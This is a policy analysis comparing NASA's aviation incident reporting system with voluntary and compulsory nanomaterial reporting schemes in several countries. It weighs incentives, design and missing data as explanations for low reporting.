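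Most people who report to ASRS today have told their employer first, so the usual account, in which pilots confide in NASA because they trust no one else, fits only a minority of reports. Trust in a neutral recipient may have been crucial in 1976. The current pattern still supports the broader view that design matters, because the airlines' programmes also offer protection and make reporting easy. It also suggests that a scheme can work without a neutral recipient once people have learned to trust the rules.

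### What the figures cannot show

ASRS receives many reports, but that number alone is not enough to calculate its capture rate. NASA cautions that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of the events they describe. The FAA lists several reasons people may not report, including never having heard of ASRS or thinking an incident too minor. It advises against using the data to determine trends or how common different kinds of event are.

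Individual reports can also be wrong. NASA does not verify them, and Reynard explains that analysts may not contact other people to check a reporter's account. The FAA notes, for example, that even senior pilots' estimates of how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's measurements. Some pilots may also report mainly to make a violation look less serious, although the FAA thinks this is becoming less common.

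Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020 because the pandemic reduced flying. When they rose again in 2023, NASA called the increase a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. That may be right, but the recovery in flying could also explain the increase.

NASA also tried to measure incident rates by surveying more than 29,000 pilots between 2001 and 2004 about how much they had flown and how many incidents they had seen. *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) reports that the National Research Council later concluded that design flaws made the survey unsuitable for measuring rates or trends.

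Charles Billings, a founder of ASRS, thought the value of incident reports came from studying the stories closely, not from counting them. ASRS has done well by that standard. Reynard found that reporters admitted human error in more than 70% of the first 297,000 reports. Such admissions are hard to obtain after an accident, when the crew may be dead or facing lawsuits. One good account of a misleading chart is enough to get it corrected, even if nobody knows how many other crews misread it.

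Reynard also argued that compulsory schemes may collect more reports but that voluntary schemes usually collect better ones, because volunteers want somebody to pursue the problem. This is plausible, but he offers no comparison to support it. His argument also leaves open whether a scheme can rely on volunteers when it needs reports from every company, as an inventory does.

### Why a company is not like a pilot

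NASA told the budget office that reports to the ASRS come "from individuals and not business entities". Several of the features that protect pilots would give less protection to a company reporting a hazard in its own product.

Confidentiality, for example, can be easier to protect in aviation reports than in reports about new materials. NASA can delete the names of the crew and the airline from a report about a misleading chart, and the chart's publisher still has everything it needs to correct it. But a report that a new material damages the lungs is of little use unless it identifies the material, and if only one company makes that material, readers can tell which company the report is about.

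Immunity is also harder to justify for emerging technologies than in aviation. A pilot's mistake is usually over by the time the aircraft lands, so waiving a suspension for an honest error does the public little harm. A dangerous product may still be on sale, and a regulator that promised not to use a company's report in any enforcement action might be unable to withdraw it. The regulator could instead waive fines and keep its power to restrict the product. But the company may fear the restriction more than the fine, and the waiver would not protect it from the restriction.

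The FAA's waiver also excludes deliberate violations. A company that discovers a hazard by accident but keeps selling the product has made a decision, so a similar exclusion might apply to it. The company could argue that the evidence was uncertain, and the regulator would then have to judge the company's conduct before deciding whether the immunity applied.

Even for pilots, the waiver is worth most when the FAA is likely to find out anyway. Suppose a suspension would cost a pilot $10,000 in lost pay. If there is a 20% chance that the FAA will learn of the mistake from radar, the waiver is worth $2,000 on average, which easily justifies half an hour of paperwork. If the chance is 1%, the waiver is worth only $100. A company that alone knows about a slow-acting hazard is closer to the second case, and reporting could itself start an investigation. ASRS therefore works partly because of the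 surveillance and enforcement around it, although this cannot explain why people report hazards when they have broken no rule.

Aviation was also a mature industry when ASRS began. Accident investigators, radar and flight recorders already showed much of what happened, so ASRS could concentrate on why. NASA presents its reports as a supplement to compulsory and statistical systems. A regulator of a new technology may have little evidence besides voluntary reports, so missing reports matter more.

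Defenders of the design view could reply that individual engineers and scientists inside companies might also report hazards if a neutral recipient protected them. But a chemist who reports a product against the employer's wishes is closer to a whistleblower than to a pilot admitting a mistake, and *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Hooey, 2021) states that ASRS is not a whistleblowing system. ASRS also does not need to establish who was at fault, while a dispute over a product's safety often depends on what the company knew.

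NASA itself accepts part of the incentive explanation in discussing companies' internal reporting programmes. It warns that legal liability can distort these programmes even where employees have limited immunity, and that companies may be tempted to suppress information that makes them look bad or puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Better design can still help with companies that would report if the form were shorter or if they trusted the regulator to protect their trade secrets. The ASRS record gives little reason to think that better design would be enough for companies with damaging results.

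Pilots also have the information that ASRS collects, because they were there when the incident happened. A company may not know whether its new material is toxic, even if the reporting form is well designed.

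## The view that the data do not yet exist and a voluntary scheme is a first step

Supporters of the third explanation think that most makers of nanomaterials in the 2000s could not report hazards because nobody had looked for them. Companies had not tested their products, scientists disagreed about how to test them, and regulators did not know what to ask. If this explanation is right, a voluntary scheme is a cheap way for a government to learn about a technology before it writes a law.

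### Asking before legislating

Britain's environment department, Defra, made this case in 2006, when it consulted more than 120 organisations about a voluntary scheme for nanomaterials. Some of the 37 respondents called for a compulsory scheme instead. Defra (2006) answered that it lacked the evidence to justify one. It said it would collect voluntary reports for two years, alongside publicly funded research, and would act "in the most rapid manner possible" if it found that companies needed tighter controls.

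The science was unsettled. Several organisations told Defra that many techniques for measuring nanomaterials did not yet exist, and that many of those in use were not standardised. Four years later the US Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported similar problems in *Nanotechnology* (2010). Some early studies of carbon nanotubes (tiny cylinders of carbon) did not give the tubes' length. Researchers later learned that length may affect the risk, so they could not easily compare the old results with new ones. Toxicologists also had models for predicting the behaviour of one ordinary chemical from that of another, but none for nanomaterials. A law passed in 2006 might have made companies pay for tests that scientists would soon consider inadequate.

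The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering (2006) supported the scheme as a reasonable way to learn quickly about the materials that companies were making, provided that companies took part. They told Defra to make it compulsory "without delay" if few did. But they also warned that nobody yet knew what information would settle whether nanoparticles were dangerous, and that only directed research could find out. This is a problem for the first-step argument too, since the data companies happen to hold may not show a regulator which data matter.

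Defra's position was partly circular. A duty to report is much milder than a restriction on a product, and its purpose is to produce evidence. If a government needs evidence of risk before it can require reports, companies can postpone the requirement by declining to report voluntarily.

A company can need weeks to answer a request that takes the government little effort to make. EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* (2008), the notice that launched the American scheme, estimated that a response to the basic tier would take an average of 154 hours, or about four weeks of one employee's time, even though EPA wanted only existing data. The agency based its estimate on 240 responses. The law firm WilmerHale argued in *US EPA Asks Nanomaterial Firms to Submit Hazard and Exposure Data* (2008) that the results would give EPA a better basis for later regulation than the "anecdotal and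 speculative information" it had.

Judged as a first step, a voluntary scheme can succeed even if few companies report, as long as officials use what they learn from it to write a better law.

### What 40 companies had tested

The best direct evidence that companies lacked data comes from a survey in Germany and Switzerland between December 2005 and February 2006, reported in *Risk Assessment of Engineered Nanomaterials*. Helland, Scheringer and colleagues used websites, publications and personal contacts to find 135 companies with nanomaterial products on the market. They sent each a questionnaire about the nanomaterial product it made in greatest volume. Forty replied, 20 from each country.

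Twenty-six of the 40 companies said that they did no risk assessment, 13 said that they did so sometimes or always, and one did not answer. The questionnaire did not define "risk assessment", so a company could have counted almost any kind of check. Only ten companies reported any toxicity tests; nine of them had tested for short-term effects and four for cancer. Seventeen had never considered a more basic property, their material's electrical charge in water, which strongly influences how particles behave there and in soil. Yet at least half were sure that none of their material could escape during production, use or disposal.

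The survey probably does not overstate how many companies had not assessed risks, because companies had some reason to exaggerate their precautions, although one whose assessment had a bad result might have denied doing it. The larger uncertainty is about the 95 companies that did not reply. The share of all 135 companies that had not assessed risks could be anywhere from 19%, if all of those 95 had done so, to about 90%, if none had.

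Only six of the 40 companies that took part had more than 1,000 employees. Four of those six assessed risks, compared with eight of the 33 smaller companies, though with so few companies the difference could be due to chance. Many other large companies declined by letter, writing that risk assessment was important to them but giving no details. Of the 13 participating companies that assessed risks, eight said they had reached a conclusion, but Helland and colleagues got no further response when they asked for more information about the procedures.

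The survey is therefore good evidence that many small companies had nothing to report, but it does not show whether large ones were withholding data or why companies had not tested. They may have had no suitable method or no money, or they may have preferred not to know. Helland and colleagues noted that few companies had answered the British scheme and recommended a legal duty to provide information.

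### Which materials counted

Before reporting, a company had to decide whether its product was a nanomaterial. One respondent to Defra's consultation accepted an upper limit of 100 nanometres, another suggested 200, and a third warned that unusual effects could occur at up to 1,000. People also disagreed about how many of a material's dimensions had to be that small. A thin flake is nanoscale in one dimension, a long fibre in two and a small particle in all three.

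The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, compared nine surveys from eight countries in *Information Gathering Schemes on Nanomaterials* (2011) and found that governments had settled the question differently. The table applies some of the surveys' size limits to three imaginary materials.

| Survey | Dimensions that must be small | Particle 50 nm across | Particle 150 nm across | Flake 2 nm thick, 500 nm wide |
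| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australia, Denmark | At least one under 100 nm | Yes | No | Yes |
| Germany (powders only) | At least two under 100 nm | Yes | No | No |
| United States | At least two from 1 to 100 nm | Yes | No | No |
| United Kingdom | At least two up to 200 nm | Yes | Yes | No |

A company that made all three would have had one material to report in the United States and two each in Australia and Britain, though not the same two. Officials comparing national totals could not tell whether one country had more nanomaterials or just a wider definition. The limits were also loose. Defra welcomed useful data on materials outside its range, and EPA deliberately set no firm boundaries. Companies could join more easily as a result, but it was harder to tell which ones had failed to report.

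Whether the law already covered a nanomaterial also depended on how EPA defined a new chemical. GAO explains that EPA treated the nanoscale form of a registered chemical as the same chemical. A company could start selling nanoscale titanium dioxide without a pre-market notice because ordinary titanium dioxide was on the register. Makers of fullerenes (spheres of carbon atoms), however, had to file a notice because EPA considered fullerenes a new chemical. The voluntary scheme was therefore most important for nanoscale forms of chemicals already on the register.

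People were still arguing about definitions when EPA issued a compulsory rule in 2017. The rule left out nanoparticle clumps larger than 100 nanometres. Denison and McCormick objected in *At last*, a commentary for the campaign group Environmental Defense Fund, that such clumps can break apart during use. A government may wait indefinitely if it wants everyone to agree on a definition before it issues a compulsory rule.

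### What governments thought they had learned

Six countries in the OECD comparison had response rates below 40%, but five of them said they had still obtained valuable information. Most governments that had run voluntary surveys called them a good first step. Britain, for example, reported learning enough to conclude that nanoscale cerium oxide posed no threat to health or the environment.

These governments were judging their own schemes, and some of their detailed answers were less positive. Australia said its survey had not met its objectives, and Britain said data on human health were largely missing. The United States called a voluntary scheme a good first step but, when asked what it would change, said it would make reporting compulsory.

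The Japanese evidence is mixed on whether the data existed. Japan's economy ministry told the OECD that a lack of measurement methods and toxicity tests had caused difficulties. But all six companies that reported fullerenes in the ministry's survey said they had information on toxicity to humans, though they may have meant published research rather than their own studies. Even so, a regulator that asked such companies for hazard data and received none would have reason to ask again.

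### Whether the first step caused the delay

Critics reply that a government can use a voluntary first step to delay the next one. While a voluntary scheme is running, officials can say they are acting, and companies can ask them to wait for the results. In January 2009, a year into the American scheme, the Environmental Defense Fund declared it a failure in *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety*. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Out of Hibernation* suggested that under the previous president EPA might have been content "to idly wait for more volunteers".

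The American dates allow a rough test of this charge. EPA held its first public meeting on a voluntary scheme in June 2005, and the scheme ran from January 2008 to the end of 2009. EPA proposed a compulsory reporting rule in April 2015 and published the final version on 12 January 2017.

| Stage | Period | Months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Designing the voluntary scheme | June 2005 to January 2008 | 31 |
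| Running it | January 2008 to the end of 2009 | 24 |
| Preparing a compulsory rule | Start of 2010 to April 2015 | 63 |
| Consulting on the rule and finishing it | April 2015 to January 2017 | 21 |

The process took more than eleven and a half years, seven of them after the voluntary scheme had ended. The scheme's interim report said in January 2009 that EPA would consider compulsory reporting and testing, so it cannot have encouraged the agency to wait that long. In May 2010 GAO reported that EPA intended to propose a rule that December requiring companies to notify it before making nanoscale versions of existing chemicals. EPA's eventual reporting rule, *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (2017), has a docket number from 2010.

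Denison and McCormick blame the slow progress on opposition from industry and other parts of the federal government "at every step". They had campaigned for the rule, so they were not neutral. But the dates fit their account, since the longest gap came when no voluntary scheme was running. Arnold & Porter's *EPA Issues Final Rule Requiring Reporting on Nanoscale Substances* (2017), a law firm's summary, also mentions an "outpouring of public comment" and scrutiny by the White House budget office.

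The voluntary scheme probably still delayed the rule somewhat. If EPA had started work on a rule in June 2005 and taken the same seven years, it would have finished in mid-2012, about four and a half years sooner. That is close to an upper limit on the delay, because EPA would have had to consult on what to ask anyway, and opponents might have fought a rule harder before the scheme showed how few companies would volunteer.

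EPA could also have worked on a voluntary scheme and a compulsory rule at the same time. Some commenters on its plans asked it to do so, and one pointed out that EPA's own advisory committee, NPPTAC, had recommended using compulsory powers to complement a voluntary scheme. EPA replied that it would keep considering those powers and that the data it received in the first six months would be "a factor" in its decision, but it did not say how few reports would lead to a rule.

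The 2017 rule asked for roughly the same kinds of information as the 2008 scheme, which makes it hard to argue that EPA needed the years between them to learn what to ask.

Britain moved slowly too. The academies had asked for a compulsory survey "without delay", but Britain was still only considering one when the OECD surveyed governments in 2010, two years after the British scheme closed.

### Telling missing data from withheld data

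A company that leaves the toxicity section of a form blank may never have run a test, or it may have a result it does not want to share. The simplest way to find out is to ask. Defra told companies to indicate when they had data but did not wish to disclose them. EPA invited companies to explain why information was unavailable and said it might contact them to ask. An honest company with a trade secret can easily say that it is withholding data, but a company hiding a bad result can claim to have none, and companies that never report are not asked.

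If a regulator later makes companies hand over their studies, the completion dates will help show which companies had data during the voluntary scheme. A company that completed a study before the scheme closed and did not submit it was withholding data.

Comparing materials would also help test this view. According to GAO, researchers had studied carbon black and some forms of silica far more than nanoclays or nanoscale aluminium oxide. If companies leave blanks because the data do not exist, they should send much more hazard data on carbon black than on nanoclays. If they send equally little on both, some are probably not reporting data they could easily find.

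Data can also be missing because companies choose not to produce them. If the obstacle was the lack of a reliable test, companies should start testing once scientists agree on one, without any change in the law. EPA's in-depth tier came close to a trial of this, because the agency offered to work out a testing plan with each volunteer. Few companies accepted, and EPA concluded that most "are not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials". Help with deciding what to test was evidently not enough, since volunteers still had to pay for the tests and risk an unwelcome result.

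## Who reported nanomaterials voluntarily, and what they reported

A company usually knows that it makes a nanomaterial, even if it doesn't know whether the material is toxic. What it leaves out of a report therefore helps to separate the three explanations. If it sends nothing, a lack of hazard data can't be the main reason, because regulators would have welcomed even a list of its products and their uses. If it describes a product in detail but leaves out toxicity, trade secrets are an unlikely reason, because it has already given the regulator more sensitive information.

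### Thirteen reports in Britain

The British scheme opened in September 2006 and ran for two years. Defra asked companies and universities for information about the physical and toxicological properties of their nanoscale materials, according to Chemistry World's *UK Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs launches voluntary reporting scheme*. At the launch, the physicist Gabriel Aeppli said in the Science Media Centre's *scientists respond to DEFRA’s nanotechnology voluntary reporting scheme* that he expected the paperwork to be light because Defra had not set a rigid format.

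By April 2007 Defra had received six submissions, four from industry and two from universities. It expected more, as the lawyer Lynn Bergeson (2007) noted in *Few Submissions Made Under UK's Voluntary Reporting Scheme*. Three more companies reported over the following months, bringing the total to nine. It was still nine in October 2007, according to Bergeson (2007) in *DEFRA Will Publish Revised VRS Guidance*, and in May 2008.

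Defra's advisory committee on hazardous substances thought the scheme's guidance was partly to blame. Defra planned to publish a clearer version in February 2008 and to write to companies and researchers about the scheme's importance (Bergeson, 2008, *DEFRA Posts Fifth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*). It also paid for a telephone survey of selected companies and researchers between May and August (Bergeson, 2008, *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*).

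Two more companies reported that summer, and the final total was 13, according to the UK Government (2009) in its reply to the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, an official advisory body. Four reports arrived after Defra began these efforts, following many months with none, which gives the design explanation a little support. But the scheme was also about to close, and the deadline alone could have prompted those reports. Four is also a small number of reports to get from new guidance, a letter and a round of telephone calls.

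Britain later told the OECD that the response had been very low because of concerns about confidential business information and because the form was complex. The first reason fits the incentive view and the second fits the design view. Britain recommended that a voluntary scheme ask only for basic information, and that officials vary what they ask for depending on whether a material was still in research, close to sale or already on sale.

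The OECD's tables list only eight British respondents, not 13. They also list 13 British combinations of a respondent and a material, probably because some respondents reported several materials. In a study for Defra, *An examination of the nature and application among the nanotechnologies industries*, Groves, Frater and colleagues (2009) identified 78 companies that advertised an interest in nanotechnology and were based in Britain or did substantial research or manufacturing there. Even if all eight respondents were among those companies, only about one in ten had taken part. Some of the 78 probably made no nanomaterials, so uptake among eligible companies may have been higher.

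The Royal Commission urged Defra to make reporting compulsory. The UK Government leaned towards a simpler voluntary scheme and said it would reconsider if industry did not respond. The commission also wanted companies to have a legal duty to report any reasonable suspicion that a material was dangerous, and to receive some immunity from criminal liability if they complied. This proposal came closer to the protection that pilots receive, but the government rejected it, replying that following existing safety laws might give a company a defence in court but not immunity. Britain therefore never tested whether immunity would have made companies more willing to report.

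### Australia and Germany

Australia's chemicals regulator twice asked companies to report nanomaterials voluntarily. Twenty-two companies reported 21 types of nanomaterial in 2006, but only seven companies reported six types in 2008, according to Nanowerk's *Limited response to Australian nanomaterials information call* (2010). The regulator had hoped to measure changes in the industry by comparing the two years, but Australia told the OECD that its results did not match market research and might not reflect actual use.

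The fall seems to weaken the view that companies will report once they know more about their materials, because they had two more years to learn about them. The timing of the second request may explain part of the fall, as Australia suspected that it had lost replies by setting a January deadline, during the summer holidays. The OECD's tables list 26 Australian respondents, nine of whom worked with nanomaterials, while Nanowerk gives seven. The other 17 in the OECD's tables had presumably replied to say that they had nothing to report.

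Replies from companies that didn't handle nanomaterials affect the German figures even more. German officials surveyed workplaces with the help of an industry association, which collected the answers and removed the companies' names. Companies returned 217 of the 656 questionnaires (33%), but only 45 of those 217 respondents (21%) handled nanomaterials.

About four in five respondents to the German survey had nothing to disclose, so they lost nothing by answering. The survey may therefore be less successful than it looks beside the British scheme, even though it used an intermediary, as supporters of the design explanation would recommend. A better measure is the share of companies handling nanomaterials that replied, but nobody knows how many of the 439 silent companies handled them. If the proportion was the same as among respondents, about 136 of the 656 companies handled nanomaterials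 and a third of those replied. If silent companies were more likely to handle them, the true response rate was lower.

Germany also asked only about materials that a company handled in quantities above 10 kilograms a year, and later recommended a lower limit.

### Response rates in eight countries

The OECD asked governments which broad band their response rate fell into and what had affected it. Its summary includes six countries with rates below 40%, but its table of response rates lists only five. Japan's health ministry, which ran a separate survey, did not give a response rate.

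| Country | Response rate | Respondents | Working with nanomaterials | What the government thought affected the rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Czech Republic | Over 80% | 150 workplaces | 128 workplaces | Reporting was compulsory |
| Japan (economy ministry) | Over 80% | 31 | 31 | Consulting industry while drafting the survey |
| Denmark | 40–60% | 75 | 24 | A good consultant |
| Germany | Below 40% | 217 | 45 | Voluntary, with names removed |
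| Ireland | Below 40% | Not given | Not given | Companies considered the information confidential |
| Australia | Below 20% | 26 | 9 | Timing, voluntary, amount of data requested |
| United Kingdom | Below 20% | 8 | 8 | Confidentiality, complex form |
| United States | Below 20% | 31 | 31 | Voluntary |

Japan's survey is the best evidence that a scheme's design affects how many companies respond. The economy ministry discussed the survey at length with companies and trade bodies and sent it to individual companies. It asked about a short list of named materials, such as carbon black and titanium dioxide, so companies did not have to work out whether their products counted as nanomaterials. The ministry reported a response rate above 80%, and the OECD mentions no legal duty to reply.

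Comparing Japan with Britain and America is not entirely fair, because Japan's ministry chose which companies to ask, and most of the materials on its list had been in production for decades. Makers of such materials are easier to find and have less reason to fear that a report will alert officials to a product they didn't know about. Denmark, which hired a consultant who knew the industry, also did better than most. Careful preparation may have raised response rates in both countries, but these comparisons can't show by how much.

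The countries' different methods also affect what their combined results suggest about the industry. For the 15 most commonly reported materials, the OECD lists 106 cases in which a company or workplace handled less than 10 kilograms of a material a year, and 28 in which it handled more than 1,000 kilograms. Small users outnumber large ones because of the Czech figures, which account for 95 of the 106. Czech workplaces had to report, and many were research laboratories. The other countries that gave quantities had 11 small users and 20 large ones. Small users in those countries may have been less likely to volunteer, or officials may not have looked for them.

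### The American programme

To recruit volunteers for its Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program, EPA contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations through letters, telephone calls and meetings, and its staff spoke about the programme at more than 30 events. It asked participants to submit existing information within six months of the programme's launch in January 2008.

By that deadline, 16 companies and trade associations had reported. By 8 December, 29 had reported 123 nanomaterials, and seven more had promised to report. Even if EPA had contacted all 29, they made up less than 20% of the companies and associations it contacted. The United States reported a total of only 31 respondents to the OECD, so the second year seems to have added very little.

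The figure of 123 materials also makes participation look broader than it was. The United States told the OECD that one company had submitted 58 materials, all for research and development. If those 58 are among the 123, the other 28 participants reported 65 materials, or about two each. EPA could not be sure that participants had listed everything they made.

A lack of hazard data does not easily explain why so many companies sent nothing, because a company could have reported just a material's name, quantity and use. The effort may have deterred some. Others may have worried about what EPA would do with a report, and the agency's own account suggests they had reason to.

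EPA put each submission through a review similar to the one the law requires for a new chemical, and identified 18 reported materials as possible new chemicals. EPA also said the programme had the benefit of helping it find several companies that should have filed legal notices for their carbon nanotubes or fullerenes. A company unsure of its legal position would therefore have had a good reason not to volunteer.

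Four companies agreed to join the part of the programme that involved new testing: SouthWest NanoTechnologies, Swan Chemicals, Unidym and Selah Technologies. Their materials were carbon nanotubes and a carbon nanoparticle. EPA already treated carbon nanotubes as new chemicals and could require tests of them, so nanotube makers gave up less by volunteering than, for example, a maker of nanoscale zinc oxide would have, since that material needed no pre-market notice. This pattern fits the incentive view, though four companies are too few to prove it.

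Carbon nanotubes were also prominent in the main part of the programme, where 11 American companies reported multi-walled nanotubes, more than reported any other material, according to the OECD's tables. Fear of regulation could explain why makers of nanotubes, which EPA already regulated, were readier to report. But many nanotube makers specialised in nanotechnology and may have been more likely to notice the programme than large pigment producers.

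### How EPA measured coverage

EPA compared the submissions with the two outside lists described earlier, Nanowerk's catalogue of materials and the Wilson Center's inventory of consumer products. The calculation had several steps:

1. Staff started with 2,084 possible nanomaterials in Nanowerk's catalogue. They removed those outside the programme and those that the law treated as new chemicals, including carbon nanotubes.
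2. They grouped the remaining 1,332 materials by chemical, which gave 199 chemicals. About 55 of these met EPA's cut-off of five commercial forms.
3. They then looked at 606 products in the Wilson Center's inventory. For 467 of these, they could identify or reasonably guess the nanomaterial, which gave 48 chemicals, all of which counted.
4. They combined the two lists with the submissions that companies had sent by 1 September 2008 and removed duplicates. This left 91 chemicals that companies were probably selling in nanoscale form.

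Companies had reported 28 of the 91 chemicals, but only 15 as commercial products. Every submission for the other 13 described research and development, so somebody was probably selling each of those chemicals without reporting it.

| What is counted | Estimated total | Covered by submissions | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemicals probably on sale, with any submission | 91 | 28 | 31% |
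| Chemicals probably on sale, with a submission that reported commercial production | 91 | 15 | 16% |
| Individual nanomaterials probably on sale | More than 1,000 | Not given | About 10% |

Coverage is lowest in the last row because one chemical can come in many forms. Titanium dioxide particles of 10 and 20 nanometres are the same chemical but two nanomaterials. If one company reports the smaller particles, titanium dioxide counts as covered in the first row even if nobody reports the larger ones. A toxicologist would often want to know about both, because size can affect what a particle does in the body.

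EPA acknowledged several weaknesses in its total. Some products on the lists were cosmetics or pesticides, which other laws cover, and some came from foreign companies that may never have sold them in the United States. Including these products made coverage look worse, but gaps in the lists had the opposite effect. The Wilson Center's inventory was unlikely to include products whose makers did not advertise their nanomaterials, and Nanowerk's catalogue left out nanoclays. Excluding carbon nanotubes made sense for a programme aimed mainly at existing chemicals, but it removed the material that American companies reported most often.

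The submissions give a rough idea of how much the lists missed. Four of the 15 chemicals that companies reported as commercial products were on neither list. If the lists missed the same proportion of all such chemicals, the 87 listed would be 11/15 of a true total of about 119, and the 15 reported would be 13% of that total. A sample of 15 is too small for a precise estimate, but these figures don't suggest that the programme covered most of the market.

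### The dispute over success

EPA nevertheless called the programme successful in January 2009. It said that in less than a year it had gained considerable information it would not otherwise have had, especially about companies' precautions and about materials still in research. The submissions had helped it think about how to structure future rules. They also included 12 of the 14 materials the OECD had chosen for international safety testing, and four companies had agreed to do tests.

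In the same report, EPA estimated that companies had not reported 63 of the 91 commercially relevant chemicals (69%, which EPA described as nearly two-thirds) or about 90% of the individual nanomaterials on sale. It also said that some submissions contained no hazard or exposure data and that it wanted more companies to take part.

The Environmental Defense Fund drew on these figures when it declared the programme a failure. It emphasised that submissions covered less than 10% of more than 1,000 nanomaterials and contained scant safety data, and that much of their content was withheld from the public as confidential business information. EPA and the Fund mostly agreed about what had happened, but EPA compared the submissions with how little it had known before, while the Fund compared them with what a regulator needs to know to judge whether products are safe.

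EPA's standard was too easy to meet, because almost any submission would have taught it something. Reporting 12 of the OECD's 14 materials was also easy, since one report on one form of a material was enough to count it. The agency's later decisions were closer to its critics' view. It ended the programme in December 2009 because of the limited response and began work on compulsory rules, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Needs to Manage Nanomaterial Risks More Effectively* (2011). The inspector general, who audits the agency, described industry participation as "minimal" and found that EPA still lacked the exposure and toxicity data to manage the risks effectively.

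### Why uses were easier to report than hazards

Companies that reported to EPA usually described their materials, uses and precautions, but very few sent studies of the materials' toxicity or what happens to them in the environment. EPA planned to assess in a final report whether the information was complete or useful, but that report was still unfinished when the OECD surveyed governments in 2010.

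Companies that omitted hazard data probably had none or feared the consequences of reporting it. Trade secrecy does not explain the omissions well, because a rival would generally learn more from a company's production methods than from a toxicity test, yet companies were readier to describe their production methods. They could ask EPA to keep those details confidential, and many did.

Two pieces of evidence suggest that companies lacked safety data rather than withheld it. The United States told the OECD that the limited safety data available did not come from the companies, and that most companies had based their precautions on "little, faulty or no data". If companies had held good toxicity studies, their precautions would probably have reflected them. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 private-sector participants in Britain and found that most took a precautionary approach in the workplace,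 where existing law required them to control risks. But their study of risks later in a product's life depended on cost, expertise and whether data and methods existed. A company needs precautions whether or not it has tested anything, so they are easy to report.

By January 2009, EPA had not found any submission that called for action to prevent an unreasonable risk. Companies with bad results may have chosen not to report, but the submitted reports also had so little hazard data that they would rarely have revealed such a risk.

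The OECD's combined figures seem to confirm that companies everywhere reported precautions more readily than hazards. For the 15 most common materials, it lists 137 cases in which a respondent had risk management in place and only 45 in which one had data on human toxicity. But 103 of the 137 come from the Czech survey, which reported on risk management and not on toxicity. The United States is not in these totals at all. The figures for Japan and Britain look quite different:

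| Cases in which information was available | Japan (economy ministry) | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All combinations of respondent and material | 31 | 13 |
| Physical and chemical properties | 31 | 12 |
| Human toxicity | 30 | 8 |
| Toxicity to wildlife | 21 | 6 |
| Environmental fate and exposure | 31 | 2 |
| Risk management | 31 | 3 |

In Japan, respondents said they had human toxicity data in 30 of 31 cases, which is evidence against the idea that nobody in the industry had hazard data. Eighteen of the 31 cases were carbon black, titanium dioxide or zinc oxide, which companies had been making for a long time. Data were scarcest for the newer single-walled carbon nanotubes. Of the two companies that reported them, one had data on human toxicity and neither had data on toxicity to wildlife. This is what the missing-data explanation predicts, but two companies are too few to be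 much of a test.

Companies that had some data did not necessarily have enough to assess a risk. British respondents had human toxicity data in eight of 13 cases, but the government complained that health data were largely missing. A company could have supplied one short-term test and nothing on cancer or repeated exposure. Still, the government said that data on carbon nanotubes had allowed it to take targeted measures to manage their risks.

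### The Cefas survey of offshore chemicals

A more recent British survey also produced little data, but it was probably not a voluntary scheme. The Centre for Environment, Fisheries and Aquaculture Science (Cefas), a government agency, helps run the registration system for chemicals that oil and gas companies use at sea. In June 2025, on behalf of the Dutch mining regulator, it sent a questionnaire to suppliers whose registered products contained, or might contain, nanomaterials. It asked them to report the materials' physical and chemical properties by 5 August.

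Cefas' *Nanomaterial Survey* (2026), a June notice, reported that industry had sent limited data and left many questions unanswered. Cefas planned to email the companies concerned and gave them until 1 September 2026 to send the missing information or explain why they could not.

Neither this notice nor Cefas' *Nanomaterial survey on behalf of the State Supervision of Mines (SSM)* (2025), which announced the questionnaire, says whether suppliers were legally required to complete it. But since 2021 suppliers registering a product for offshore use have had to identify any nanomaterials they deliberately add to it. The 2025 notice also warned that suppliers might have to generate missing information to meet the reporting requirement. The Nanotechnology Industries Association, a trade body, told suppliers that anyone with a registered product and identified nanomaterial content "needs to participate".

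The survey therefore doesn't count as another failure of voluntary reporting. The response may have been poor because suppliers lacked the data, since Cefas had acknowledged that some might have to produce them. Suppliers may also have seen little risk in missing a deadline, because neither notice mentions a penalty. Unlike the officials who ran the earlier schemes, Cefas knows from its own register which suppliers to ask, so it can see who has not answered and write to them again.

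## Whether compulsory reporting does better

If companies keep quiet only because reporting is against their interests, a government can fix the problem with a legal duty to report and a penalty that makes silence worse for them. Such a duty does not give companies data they never had or make a confusing form clearer, so the results of compulsory schemes help to show how much of the underperformance of voluntary schemes comes from incentives.

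### France's register of nanomaterials

France passed a law in 2010 that obliges companies and laboratories to declare their nanomaterials, and opened an online register, R-Nano, in January 2013. Anyone who makes or imports at least 100 grams of a nanomaterial a year, or distributes that much to professional users, must file an annual declaration for each substance. The declaration covers the material's identity, quantity and uses, and the professional customers who received it.

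About 670 French organisations met the obligation in the first year, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *1er recensement des nanoparticules*. The later figures come from the environment ministry's annual study, *Éléments issus des déclarations des substances à l’état nanoparticulaire* (2026).

| Year | French organisations reporting | Declarations, including foreign suppliers' |
| --- | --- | --- |
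| 2013 | About 670 | 3,409 |
| 2014 | 1,490 | 10,417 |
| 2015 | 1,518 | 14,583 |
| 2017 | 1,391 | 10,308 |
| 2020 | 1,195 | 10,871 |
| 2023 | 1,094 | 9,839 |
| 2024 | 1,096 | 8,585 |
| 2025 | 1,092 | 9,799 |

The number of reporting organisations more than doubled in the second year, which suggests that many had missed the first deadline. If every organisation that reported in 2014 was already required to report in 2013, compliance in the first year was about 45%. The decline since 2015 is harder to interpret because the ministry has no independent count to check it against. Companies may have merged or stopped using nanomaterials, or some may still use them but no longer declare them.

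Even in its first year, France's compulsory scheme drew reports from far more organisations than the British voluntary scheme, which received 13 reports in two years. This comparison somewhat overstates France's advantage, because most of the organisations that file are distributors of materials made by others. But only a very large adjustment would close the gap.

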